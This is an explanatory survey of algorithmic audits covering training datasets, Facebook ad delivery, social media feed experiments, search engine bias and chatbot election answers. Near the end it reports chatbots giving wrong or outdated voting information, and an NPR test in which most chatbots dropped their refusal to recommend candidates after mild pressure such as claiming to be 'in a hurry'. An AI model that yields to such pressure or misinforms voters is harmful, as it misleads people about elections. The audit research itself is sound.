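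When the same model simply read 300 documents that the filters had been least sure were Slovak, it produced more confirmed rules than the agent did, at less than half the cost. But the agent also measured how common each fault was and explained why the filters had missed it. Anyone can now run the agent's rules on the whole collection in under a second and reuse them on later versions.

### Data that outsiders cannot see

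All of these auditors worked on published datasets, but most commercial developers don't disclose their training data. Prabhu and Birhane could say almost nothing about JFT-300M, a collection of more than 300 million images used in well-known Google research, because Google had never released it. Auditors therefore study open datasets and argue that closed ones probably have similar faults. The argument is strongest when both draw on the same source, such as Common Crawl. It is weaker for anything that depends on a company's own filters, which may be better or worse than LAION's, and it hardly applies to text that a company has bought or taken from its users' conversations.

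Publishing a dataset also exposes its publisher to scrutiny that a company can avoid by publishing nothing. Outside inspection led LAION to withdraw its main dataset for eight months. Hong and colleagues acknowledged that their audit might encourage more secrecy, but noted that developers were already secretive.

A finished model can give some clues about its training data. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers build the list of tokens from strings that are common in a large body of text. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, researchers noticed that many of its longest Chinese tokens were phrases from spam, gambling and pornography sites. This suggests that such phrases were common in the text used to build the token list, which may not be the same as the training data. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*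 (2026) applies the idea to open collections of text by building a token list from a sample of each collection, sorting the tokens by the kind of content they come from and using the counts to estimate how polluted the collection is.

Another approach is to test whether a model has learned from a particular text, but it is hard to know when such a test is right. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses passages from 105 books published by 2021, which the tested models could have learned from, and 60 published in 2023, which should be too recent. However, an old book may never have been in the training data, and old and new books differ in style and subject, so a test could appear to work by detecting a book's age. The study therefore also uses Pythia, a family of models whose public training data shows which scientific papers were included.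 Auditors can check such a test properly only on models with public training data, although they need it most for models whose data is undisclosed.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The six-page template, issued in July 2025, covers public and private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data (text or images that another model produced). Companies must also describe how they respected limits on copying and removed illegal content. Most must list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took. An auditor could compare that list with the sites' robots.txt files, but could not count slurs, wrong labels or passports in the training data, because the summary does not give access to it.

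The duty to publish a summary of training content has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the law delayed enforcement by a year and gave providers of older models until August 2027 to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026. They found five, none from a major developer, although several major developers had released updated models since the duty began.

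## Audits of social media feeds and advertising, 2018–2026

Social media platforms assemble a feed afresh for each person, based on what that person has clicked on, what advertisers are bidding and what other people have just posted. Auditors therefore cannot download a feed and inspect it like a training dataset. Advertising was easier to audit, because auditors could buy advertisements and platforms tell buyers who saw them. To audit recommended posts and videos, they had to run fake accounts, recruit volunteers or work with the platform.

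### Same target audience, different viewers

In 2016 ProPublica bought housing advertisements on Facebook that excluded people by "ethnic affinity", and Facebook later removed many such targeting options. But targeting determines only who may see an advertisement. Facebook then chooses which advertisement to show in each available space through an automatic auction, and the winner depends partly on the bids and partly on a prediction of how the user will respond. When the US housing department alleged that this delivery stage was discriminatory, Facebook replied that the department had no evidence.

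For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues bought advertisements on Facebook. They ran sets of advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so that every advertisement in a set faced the same competition. Any difference in who saw them therefore had to come from how Facebook handled their content.

Facebook reports viewers' sex and location but not their race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, to upload lists of white voters from the Raleigh and Wilmington areas and Black voters from other parts of the state, such as Charlotte. A viewer in Raleigh was then almost certainly one of the white voters. The researchers could not infer the race of the about 10 per cent of viewers who were outside these areas.

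Advertisements for eleven kinds of job reached audiences that differed widely by gender and race. The audience for lumber jobs was more than 90 per cent male and more than 70 per cent white, while the audience for janitor jobs was more than 65 per cent female and more than 75 per cent Black. The Black share of the audience for housing advertisements ranged from 51 to 72 per cent. Raising the daily budget from $1 to $50 cut the share of men in the audience from over 55 per cent to under 45, probably because women cost more to reach.

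Viewers' clicks could have caused the differences between jobs, as Sweeney had suspected of the arrest advertisements. To test this, Ali and colleagues took pictures with stereotypically male or female appeal and made them 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the picture. Among all US users, the "male" squares reached an audience that was 58 per cent men, and the "female" squares reached an audience that was 44 per cent men. Viewers couldn't see any difference between the squares, so Facebook's software must have classified the pictures and chosen the audience accordingly.

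### Separating qualifications from sex

US law lets an advertiser prefer people with the qualifications a job requires, so a skewed audience for a job ad is not necessarily evidence of discrimination. Facebook could still have argued, for example, that more men than women are qualified to cut timber. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) controlled for qualifications by comparing ads for pairs of jobs that need the same skills but have different workforces. Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but 98 per cent of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. If a platform shows the Instacart ad to relatively more women than the Domino's ad, differences in qualifications can't explain it.

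They ran three such pairs on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, each with three separate audiences. For each pair, they compared the share of women among the people who saw each advertisement, and counted a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors as significant. On Facebook, all nine gaps were significant and in the same direction as the gender differences in the existing workforces. On LinkedIn, only one gap was significant, by a narrow margin. If no skew existed, nine tests with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would still have a 37 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result.

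The LinkedIn result is weaker than the contrast suggests. In one of the driver tests, women accounted for 233 of the 474 viewings of the Domino's advertisement for which the researchers could infer the viewer's sex, and 232 of 426 for Instacart. Women's share was 5.3 points higher for Instacart, in line with the stereotype, a gap of 1.59 standard errors. The 95 per cent interval runs from −1.2 to 11.8 points, so this test could have missed a substantial skew. LinkedIn had also withheld the location of more than 40 per cent of these viewings.

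An advertiser can ask Facebook to find people likely to apply or to reach as many people as possible. Choosing the broader reach reduced the skew, but seven of the nine comparisons remained significant. Imana and colleagues concluded that the platform was responsible as well as the advertiser's choice of objective. The study's advertising cost nearly $5,000, and the work did not need either company's cooperation.

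### Meta's settlement with the Justice Department

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over housing advertisements and settled the same day. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing and paid $115,054, the highest penalty the law allowed. Meta also agreed to change how it delivered housing advertisements and to accept outside checks. Its new Variance Reduction System compares the people who see an advertisement with those eligible to see it, then adjusts bids to correct any imbalance.

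The settlement measures each viewing, or impression, and defines variance as

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − actual share|.

If men and women should each receive half of the impressions but the split is 40 to 60, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so a tenth of the impressions went to the wrong group. A group's eligible share is its share of all ad impressions shown to eligible users on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. Meta does not record users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

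Meta had to keep variance low for an agreed percentage of advertisements, and the consultancy Guidehouse checked the results every four months. Meta proposed the firm, the Justice Department consented, and Meta pays it. This makes it a contracted audit, although the settlement calls the reviewer an independent third party. The figures below come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (March 2024) and its October report of the same name. They cover housing advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions.

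| Requirement | Target share of advertisements | Sept–Dec 2023 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Variance by estimated race of 10% or less | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race of 5% or less | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but the firm had applied the agreed formula to totals that Meta supplied. It could not see records of individual users, so it tested Meta's process on invented data. The test led Meta to discover that its software often drew smaller samples of eligible users than intended. Guidehouse estimated that the fault was too small to change the verdict.

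Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, asked whether meeting the targets helps anyone. The targets count impressions rather than people, so an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as equally split. They also count every advertisement equally, however many impressions it receives. One target allows Meta to leave out 19 per cent of advertisements. Using political advertisements as a stand-in, the researchers calculated that leaving out the largest ones could exempt 79 per cent of impressions. They found no evidence that Meta does this, but Guidehouse's published checks would not rule it out. Upturn pointed out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) that Meta can also meet the targets by "leveling down", or showing an advertisement to fewer people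 in the favoured group without showing it to more in the other.

To test the system, Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of identical advertisements and declared one of each pair to be for housing, which switches the system on. They used advertisements for things like golf and hair products, since running a real housing advertisement undeclared would break Meta's rules. Variance by race exceeded 10 per cent in all 18 comparisons without the system and fell below 10 per cent in all 18 with it. Since outsiders can't see the eligible shares, the researchers estimated them from the average audience of the corrected advertisements, a method that somewhat favours the system. On average, the corrected advertisements reached 9.8 per cent fewer people and cost 12 per cent more per person reached. Splitting the budget between groups worked better in the researchers' tests, so the loss does not seem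 inevitable.

Meta welcomed Guidehouse's first verification in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) and announced plans to extend the system, which it later did for job and credit advertisements. This extension is voluntary and has no legal targets, whereas the housing version is backed by a court. The voluntary version had much less effect when Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product advertisement under each label. The audience was 60 to 65 per cent Black with no label, 55 to 60 per cent when the advertisement was declared as a job or credit offer, and about 43 per cent when it was declared as housing, close to the estimated eligible share of 42 per cent.

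That court's oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. The department's web page on the case lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last of them revised in December 2024.

### Does YouTube radicalise its viewers?

To find out which videos YouTube recommends, early auditors used sock puppets, which are automated accounts that pose as viewers. These accounts had no viewing history. One such study found that about 5 per cent of the paths through YouTube's recommendations led from moderate to extreme channels, and another found about 16 per cent. But YouTube tailors its recommendations to what people have watched, so an account without a history may get unusual ones.

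Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, trained 100,000 sock puppet accounts on videos with a particular political leaning and then followed the recommendations. Their first version reported that YouTube led users, especially on the right, to increasingly radical videos. The version published in the journal PNAS in 2023 was more cautious, reporting that recommendations matched an account's politics but did not become meaningfully more extreme as the accounts followed them. Channels the researchers classed as problematic, such as conspiracy channels, made up at most 2.5 per cent of recommendations, though about 36 per cent of the accounts encountered at least one.

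In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) started from real people's viewing histories, which the research company Nielsen had recorded. Several bots first watched the same person's videos, for half as long as the person had, so that YouTube would treat them alike. One bot then continued with the videos the person watched next, while the others chose only from the recommendations. The bots that followed the recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing on average, and the difference was largest for people who watched a lot of partisan material. When a bot switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video lost their partisan slant within about 30 videos.

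The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they compare the recommendations with different things. If someone gets half of their viewing from far-right channels, YouTube's recommendations might contain 30 per cent far-right videos for this person and 1 per cent for a typical viewer. Haroon's design would correctly detect a strong slant towards the person's existing views, and Hosseinmardi's would correctly show that the recommendations were more moderate than the person's own choices. The designs also give the accounts different viewing histories, which matters because real people rarely watch only political videos of one leaning.

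Hosseinmardi's method is better suited to testing whether recommendations push people further than they would go alone. But a user's history from 2021 or 2022 may already reflect years of recommendations, so the method cannot show how the user acquired their tastes. It also does not cover YouTube before 2019, when the company changed its system to recommend less borderline material.

Neither team measured anyone's opinions, but Liu and colleagues did in a 2025 paper. They built a copy of YouTube and varied the slant of its recommendations for nearly 9,000 people. The slant affected what people watched but had little detectable effect on their political attitudes. Participants used the site only briefly, so the experiment can't rule out a slower effect.

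### The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Academics needed the owner's help to run longer experiments on a working platform. Before the 2020 US election, Meta agreed to alter the feeds of consenting users while a team of academics designed the studies with its staff. In one study, Guess and colleagues randomly assigned some of 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Those on Facebook also saw fewer uncivil posts. Neither group's political attitudes measurably changed.

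In an experiment on 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan and colleagues kept the ranked feed but cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Again, this changed what people saw but did not change any of eight measures of attitude, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. The results, published in 2023, seemed to show that the ranked feed did not polarise its users, at least within three months.

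In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues challenged the finding about untrustworthy sources in a letter to *Science*. They pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook around the election, some of them to limit false claims of voter fraud, and estimated that these changes had reduced users' views of misinformation by at least 24 per cent. The comparison group used the ranked feed, so it saw less misinformation than usual. The experiment still shows how that version of the feed compared with a feed of the newest posts, but not how Facebook's normal ranking would have compared. The experiment's researchers stood by their results.

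The dispute affects the finding about misinformation more than the findings about attitudes, though a more polarising feed might have had more effect on attitudes. It also exposed a weakness in relying on the audited company for access, since Meta could change the system being studied while the experiment was running. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, had already concluded that the research was trustworthy but should not be a model for later collaborations, because Meta had too much control over what the academics could ask.

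### Experiments on X without the company's help

X users can choose between a ranked feed and one with the newest posts from accounts they follow, so researchers can compare the two without access to X's systems. Milli and colleagues did this with 806 users in early 2023 and published the results in 2025. In the ranked feed, 62 per cent of political posts expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the newest-first feed. 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026) reports a study of 715 US users that also found that the ranking promotes posts that provoke anger. Reactions, especially replies, made such posts more visible, and the effect was stronger for people who called themselves Democrats.

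Piccardi and colleagues changed the feed themselves. During the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down for some people and up for others. People who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The effect is small, but it shows that the order of posts can change feelings towards the other party, at least while the feed is reordered.

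In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 US users to either X's newest-first feed or its ranked feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Users who switched from the newest-first feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party loyalty and dislike of the other party did not change.

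Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. The researchers' explanation is that the ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts then kept appearing in the newest-first feed. This suggests that Guess and colleagues could have missed an earlier effect on Facebook, because they only tested switching the ranking off, and did so with people who had used it for years. But Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 were different systems, and X has changed its ranking since.

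*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) describes a limit shared by all of these experiments. People who write posts learn from ranking what spreads, which gradually changes the supply of posts available to everyone. An experiment that alters a few thousand feeds doesn't change that supply, so both of its groups still see posts drawn from it.

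### TikTok before the 2024 election

TikTok is harder to audit because its main feed consists mostly of recommended videos from strangers. Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) therefore returned to sock puppet accounts. In 323 experiments over 27 weeks before the 2024 election, they had accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia watch Republican or Democratic videos and recorded what TikTok recommended next. Language models labelled the political stance of the roughly 394,000 videos the accounts watched.

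In an audit of TikTok in three states, Republican accounts received about 11.8 per cent more recommendations that matched their party than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more recommendations from the opposing side than Republican accounts did. The imbalance appeared in each state and was mostly due to videos attacking the other party. It remained after the researchers allowed for likes, views and followers. The audit does not show that TikTok intended the imbalance, that real users experienced it to the same degree or that it changed how anyone voted. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's US business and said it would retrain the recommendation system on American data, so the figures may no longer hold.

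### The fight over access

A browser extension like the one in Piccardi's experiment collects data from the user instead of the platform, and Facebook had already tried to stop one such tool. The Ad Observatory at New York University asked volunteers to install an extension that copied the political advertisements they saw and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others on the project, which also cut off their access to its official advertising archive. Facebook said it was protecting privacy, as its agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required. The commission replied within days that the agreement did not forbid research in the public interest.

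In August 2024, less than three months before the US election, Meta also shut down CrowdTangle, its own tool for showing outsiders which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had bought CrowdTangle in 2016, and reporters used it to follow rumours as they grew. The replacement, the Meta Content Library, contains some information that CrowdTangle lacked, including how many times people viewed a post. But academics and non-profit researchers have to apply for access, and most newsrooms do not qualify.

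Twitter had been the easiest platform to study, because researchers could collect large numbers of posts through its API for free. In 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, it ended free access and asked large users for $42,000 a month or more, far beyond most university budgets. Researchers in the EU have since gained a legal right to request data from very large platforms.

In July 2023 X also sued one of its critics, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published reports that hate speech was spreading on the platform. X accused the group of breaching its terms of service by collecting posts automatically, and claimed that the reports had cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that the lawsuit was about punishing the group for its speech. X appealed. The losses X claimed came from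 advertisers who had read the reports, so the ruling gives auditors some protection when a company's real complaint is about what they published. It does not settle cases where a platform can show that the collecting itself did damage.

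## Audits of search engines and chatbots that answer questions, 2013–2026

Search engines are in one way easier to audit than social media feeds, because an auditor can send the same query from many accounts and compare the results. Early audits measured how much results differed between people and whether they leaned towards one political party. In 2024 Google began putting AI-written answers at the top of its results page, and people now ask chatbots many of the same questions they ask search engines. Auditors now also have to check whether these answers are true and whether the cited sources support them.

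### How much results differ between people

In 2011 the campaigner Eli Pariser warned that search engines could enclose people in a "filter bubble" by showing them only what they were likely to want. During the Egyptian revolution, some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" got news of the protests, while others got travel agencies. Anikó Hannák's group, which later ran the hotel-price study, measured the effect in late 2012 and early 2013. The group published its Google results in 2013, and *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) added Bing and DuckDuckGo.

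The team paid 200 Google users and 100 Bing users $2 each to run 80 searches through its server. As in the hotel-price study, the server repeated each search at the same time from two new accounts, which served as controls. The researchers compared the pages position by position. Participants' results differed from a new account's more often than the two new accounts' results differed from each other, by 11.7 percentage points on Google and 15.8 on Bing. Most of the personalisation on Google reflected location. For example, people who searched for a shop chain such as Gap saw different branches.

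To find out which traits mattered, the researchers created accounts that differed in one trait at a time and had each account run 120 searches a day for 30 days. They compared the lists with two measures:

Jaccard index = (results on both lists) / (results on at least one list)

Kendall's tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs)

Two pages of ten results that share nine contain eleven different results between them, so their Jaccard index is 9/11 = 0.82. The index ignores order, so the team also needed tau. If one page lists three results as A, B, C and another lists them as A, C, B, two of the three pairs keep their order and one is reversed, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

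Only being logged in and the location of the user's internet address measurably changed the results. Age, gender, browser and search history did not. This is evidence against a strong filter bubble in 2013, but the method could miss some personalisation. For technical reasons the participants' Google searches had to be unencrypted, and Google switched off some personalisation for such searches. The team also waited 11 minutes between searches to keep one from affecting the next, because someone who searched for "hawaii" and then the clothing chain "urban outfitters" got shops in Hawaii. The wait removed an effect that real users experience.

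### Separating content from ranking

Search results can favour one political party even when everyone sees the same results. The ranking can cause this, but if most of the available material leans one way, even a neutral ranking will show that lean. In *Quantifying Search Bias*, Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017) developed a method to separate bias in the ranking from bias in the material, and applied it to Twitter's search engine.

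Suppose each tweet has a score s, which is +1 if it leans Democratic and −1 if it leans Republican. The input bias is the average score of all n tweets that match the query:

input bias = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n.

The output bias gives more weight to tweets near the top, where people look most. The auditor calculates B(1), the score of the first tweet, then B(2), the average of the first two, and so on down to position r. Then

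output bias = (B(1) + B(2) + … + B(r))/r

ranking bias = output bias − input bias.

Here is an example in which only five tweets match the query.

| Position | Score | Average score down to this position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | +1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | +1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.20 |

The input bias is 0.20, because three of the five tweets lean Democratic. The output bias is the average of the last column, 0.61, so the ranking bias, the difference between the two, is 0.41. If the site showed the same tweets in reverse order, the output bias would be −0.23, a Republican lean, and the ranking bias would be −0.43. The top tweet counts in all five averages, so it has 46 per cent of the weight, compared with 4 per cent for the last tweet.

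Kulshrestha and colleagues ran 25 political queries on Twitter in December 2015, during a week with two presidential debates. The matching tweets leaned Democratic on average, and the ranking changed the size of the lean and sometimes its direction. Tweets about each party's most popular candidate leaned towards the opposing party. The ranking reduced this lean for the Democrat but increased it for the Republican. A ranking that simply placed popular tweets higher could have the same effect if the Republican's critics were more widely read, so the result does not show that Twitter meant to favour the Democrats.

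The researchers could measure the input because they could collect the tweets that matched a query. Outsiders can't do this for Google, which doesn't reveal all the pages that match a query.

### What Google showed and what people chose

Ronald Robertson and colleagues partly solved this problem in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (2018). After Donald Trump's inauguration, 187 volunteers installed a browser extension that saved their search results. The researchers scored each website from −1 (only Democrats in a large panel of Twitter users shared its links) to 1 (only Republicans did). They treated the plain average of the scores on each results page as the input to Google's ranking, and compared it with an average that gave higher-ranked results more weight. Google's ranking moved the average page slightly to the right, because the results near the bottom leaned further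 left than those near the top. The team found little evidence of a filter bubble.

That study measured what people saw but not what they did with it. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) recorded both, with volunteers' permission, during the 2018 and 2020 US elections for *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*. The 2020 data include 227,659 pages of results from 459 people. The table gives the gap between the average scores of strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

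| News sites | Gap, 2018 | Gap, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in their Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Visited from those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap between partisans in what Google showed them was about as small as the difference between the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. The gap in the sites they visited by any route was equal to the difference between Fox News and Breitbart. The differences in search results were largely due to people's queries, age and other characteristics, not to Google treating partisans differently.

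In 2020, only 0.72 per cent of search results pages linked to an unreliable news site, and about 12 per cent of participants accounted for 90 per cent of visits to these sites. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) also found that news sites drew a more politically mixed audience through Google than through other browsing.

Given these studies, Google's ranking is unlikely to be the main cause of partisan reading, at least among people willing to install such an extension. But the scores apply to whole websites, so researchers could not use them to tell whether Google favoured a newspaper's articles about one party over its articles about the other.

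### Pictures of people at work

Auditors have also examined how image search represents gender and race. Danaé Metaxa and colleagues, in *An Image of Society* (2021), searched for pictures of common occupations and compared the people shown with the American workforce. For an occupation where half the workers were women, about 42 per cent of the people pictured were women. For one where 22 per cent of the workers were people of colour, 16 per cent of the people pictured were people of colour. The representation of women had hardly improved since a similar audit in 2015.

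The result depends on the standard the auditors chose. A search engine whose pictures matched the workforce exactly would pass this audit and still show very few women in male-dominated occupations. Metaxa's team therefore also tested how people responded to different mixes of pictures. The mix affected people's impressions of an occupation and whether they felt they would belong in it.

### When the engine writes the answer

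Jaccard's index and Kendall's tau can compare lists of links but are little use for written answers, because two answers can give different deadlines in almost the same words, or agree completely without sharing a sentence. A person therefore has to establish the correct answer and judge each response against it. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an audit of election answers by a group that studies disinformation, treated these two tasks as separate steps. It also tested ordinary voters' questions separately from hostile ones and compared results in English and Spanish.

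Answers can also change each time someone asks the same question. If a chatbot gives a wrong date one time in five, an auditor who asks once has an 80 per cent chance of missing the error. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, the auditor has to ask 14 times.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, carried out one of the largest international audits of AI assistants' answers about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries scored more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 per cent of answers, and included attributing false claims to broadcasters that had not made them. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of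 its answers, compared with fewer than 25 per cent for each of the other assistants.

The 45 per cent figure includes problems other than inaccuracy. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* puts major problems of accuracy at 20 per cent. The graders worked for organisations with a stake in the result, since the broadcasters were pressing regulators to enforce laws on the integrity of information (EBU, 2025). The share of answers to the BBC's questions that had significant problems fell from 51 per cent in the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, to 37 per cent in this one, according to ASIS International. Since then, the companies have replaced most of the models tested.

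Google's AI Overviews reach more people than any of these assistants. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) put their reach at over two billion people and note that users may not realise that AI wrote the answer. The AI start-up Oumi tested Overviews for the *New York Times* with questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* (The Decoder) reports that 85 per cent of the answers were correct when Google used Gemini 2 and 91 per cent after it moved to Gemini 3.

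But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37 to 56 per cent. Although more answers were correct than before, the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54 per cent (0.85 × 0.63) to 40 per cent (0.91 × 0.44).

Google said the study had "serious holes". The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026) reports that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, a widely repeated conclusion that does go too far. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9 per cent of that is 51 million. This calculation assumes that every search produces an Overview and that people's searches are as hard as the benchmark's questions.

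In *Auditing Google’s AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann, Hannák and colleagues used 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care. They compared each AI Overview with the Featured Snippet (a passage that Google quotes from a website) on the same page. The two were inconsistent in 33 per cent of cases. This comparison can reveal conflicts even if the auditor doesn't know the right answer, but it can't show which of the two is wrong. Only 11 per cent of the Overviews included a medical safeguard, such as advice to see a doctor.

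### Voting questions and the developer interface

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good hired the consultancy Dewey Square Group to test seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, AI Overviews and AI Mode (Google's chatbot-style search). The testers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions so that the questions would resemble what voters type. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

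In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. In 5.9 per cent of answers, the fault could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's voting answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's were wrong or out of date. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

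When the testers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32 per cent of the attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 per cent for the same questions in English. An audit that scored only the accuracy of completed answers would not show this difference.

Error rates from different audits are hard to compare. The non-profit found a clear factual error in 5.1 per cent of answers to all its election questions. Forum AI had tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok a few months earlier and found at least one error in nearly 36 per cent of election answers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The two audits covered different products and questions, and may have set different thresholds for an error.

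NPR reported the results of the voting tests on 2 November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the testers had partly used its API, the interface for developers, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The non-profit replied that a separate internal check had found Claude's API and web answers comparable. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's responses to election questions.

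Anthropic's objection is plausible because its website adds standing instructions to the model and can add search tools or notices that point to official sources, whereas developers who use the API choose what to add. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, notes that Anthropic had recently changed the default instructions on Claude's website to improve its responses to requests for voting advice. An audit conducted through the API can miss the effect of such a change on the answers voters read.

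Still, safeguards on the website would have to prevent about 70 per cent of Claude's recorded errors to bring its error rate down to ChatGPT's. The non-profit's check suggests that they don't, but outsiders need more than an internal comparison to be sure. Using Hannák's design, an auditor could put each question to the website and the API at the same moment, twice each, and see whether answers from the two interfaces differ more than repeated answers from the same one. The graders should not know which interface produced each answer.

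Hannák's group had earlier used Google's ordinary search page because search APIs sometimes returned different results. In January 2024, experts used APIs to test five AI models on election questions, and Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that they rated about half of the answers inaccurate. One answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message. The organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that APIs don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites. API tests are useful for judging apps that other companies build on a model, but to find out what voters are told, auditors have to test the products voters use.

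The account used in an audit matters as well as the interface. States United's *AI and Elections* tested Google's AI both in a private browsing session and through an account with a history of visiting sites sceptical of elections. In both tests, Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election website only some of the time, as did ChatGPT.

The wording of the questions can also make a test unlike ordinary use. NPR's reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, often including a claim to be "in a hurry", every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters. OpenAI replied that the experiment was designed to elicit such answers and did not represent how most people use ChatGPT. Anthropic estimated in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026)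 that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01 per cent of US conversations on Claude's website. NPR's test is good evidence that the refusals can fail under mild pressure, but it does not show how many voters received such lists.

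## The first audits required by law, on hiring tools in New York and large platforms in Europe, 2021–2026

Companies, journalists or researchers chose to do almost all the audits described so far, apart from the checks on Meta's housing advertisements, which came out of a lawsuit. Two laws have since made audits compulsory. In late 2021 the New York City Council passed Local Law 144, which since July 2023 has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain hiring software. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a yearly audit of every very large platform, meaning an online platform or search engine that has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and is on the European Commission's list. The main social media companies published their first audit reports under the act in late 2024.

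### Who must audit a hiring tool in New York

The New York law covers employers and employment agencies that fill jobs based in the city, including remote jobs that report to an office there. These employers and agencies may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the rule, as Mayuga (2025), then its commissioner, told the council in *Impact of Automation on the New York City Workforce*.

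Whether a program counts as such a tool depends on how much weight the employer gives it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the department's test. The law applies if the employer relies on the program's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. For example, a firm that bases 40 per cent of its decision on a résumé-scoring program and 30 per cent on each of two interviews needs an audit, but a firm using the same program doesn't need one if the score counts for 30 per cent and a single interview for 70 per cent.

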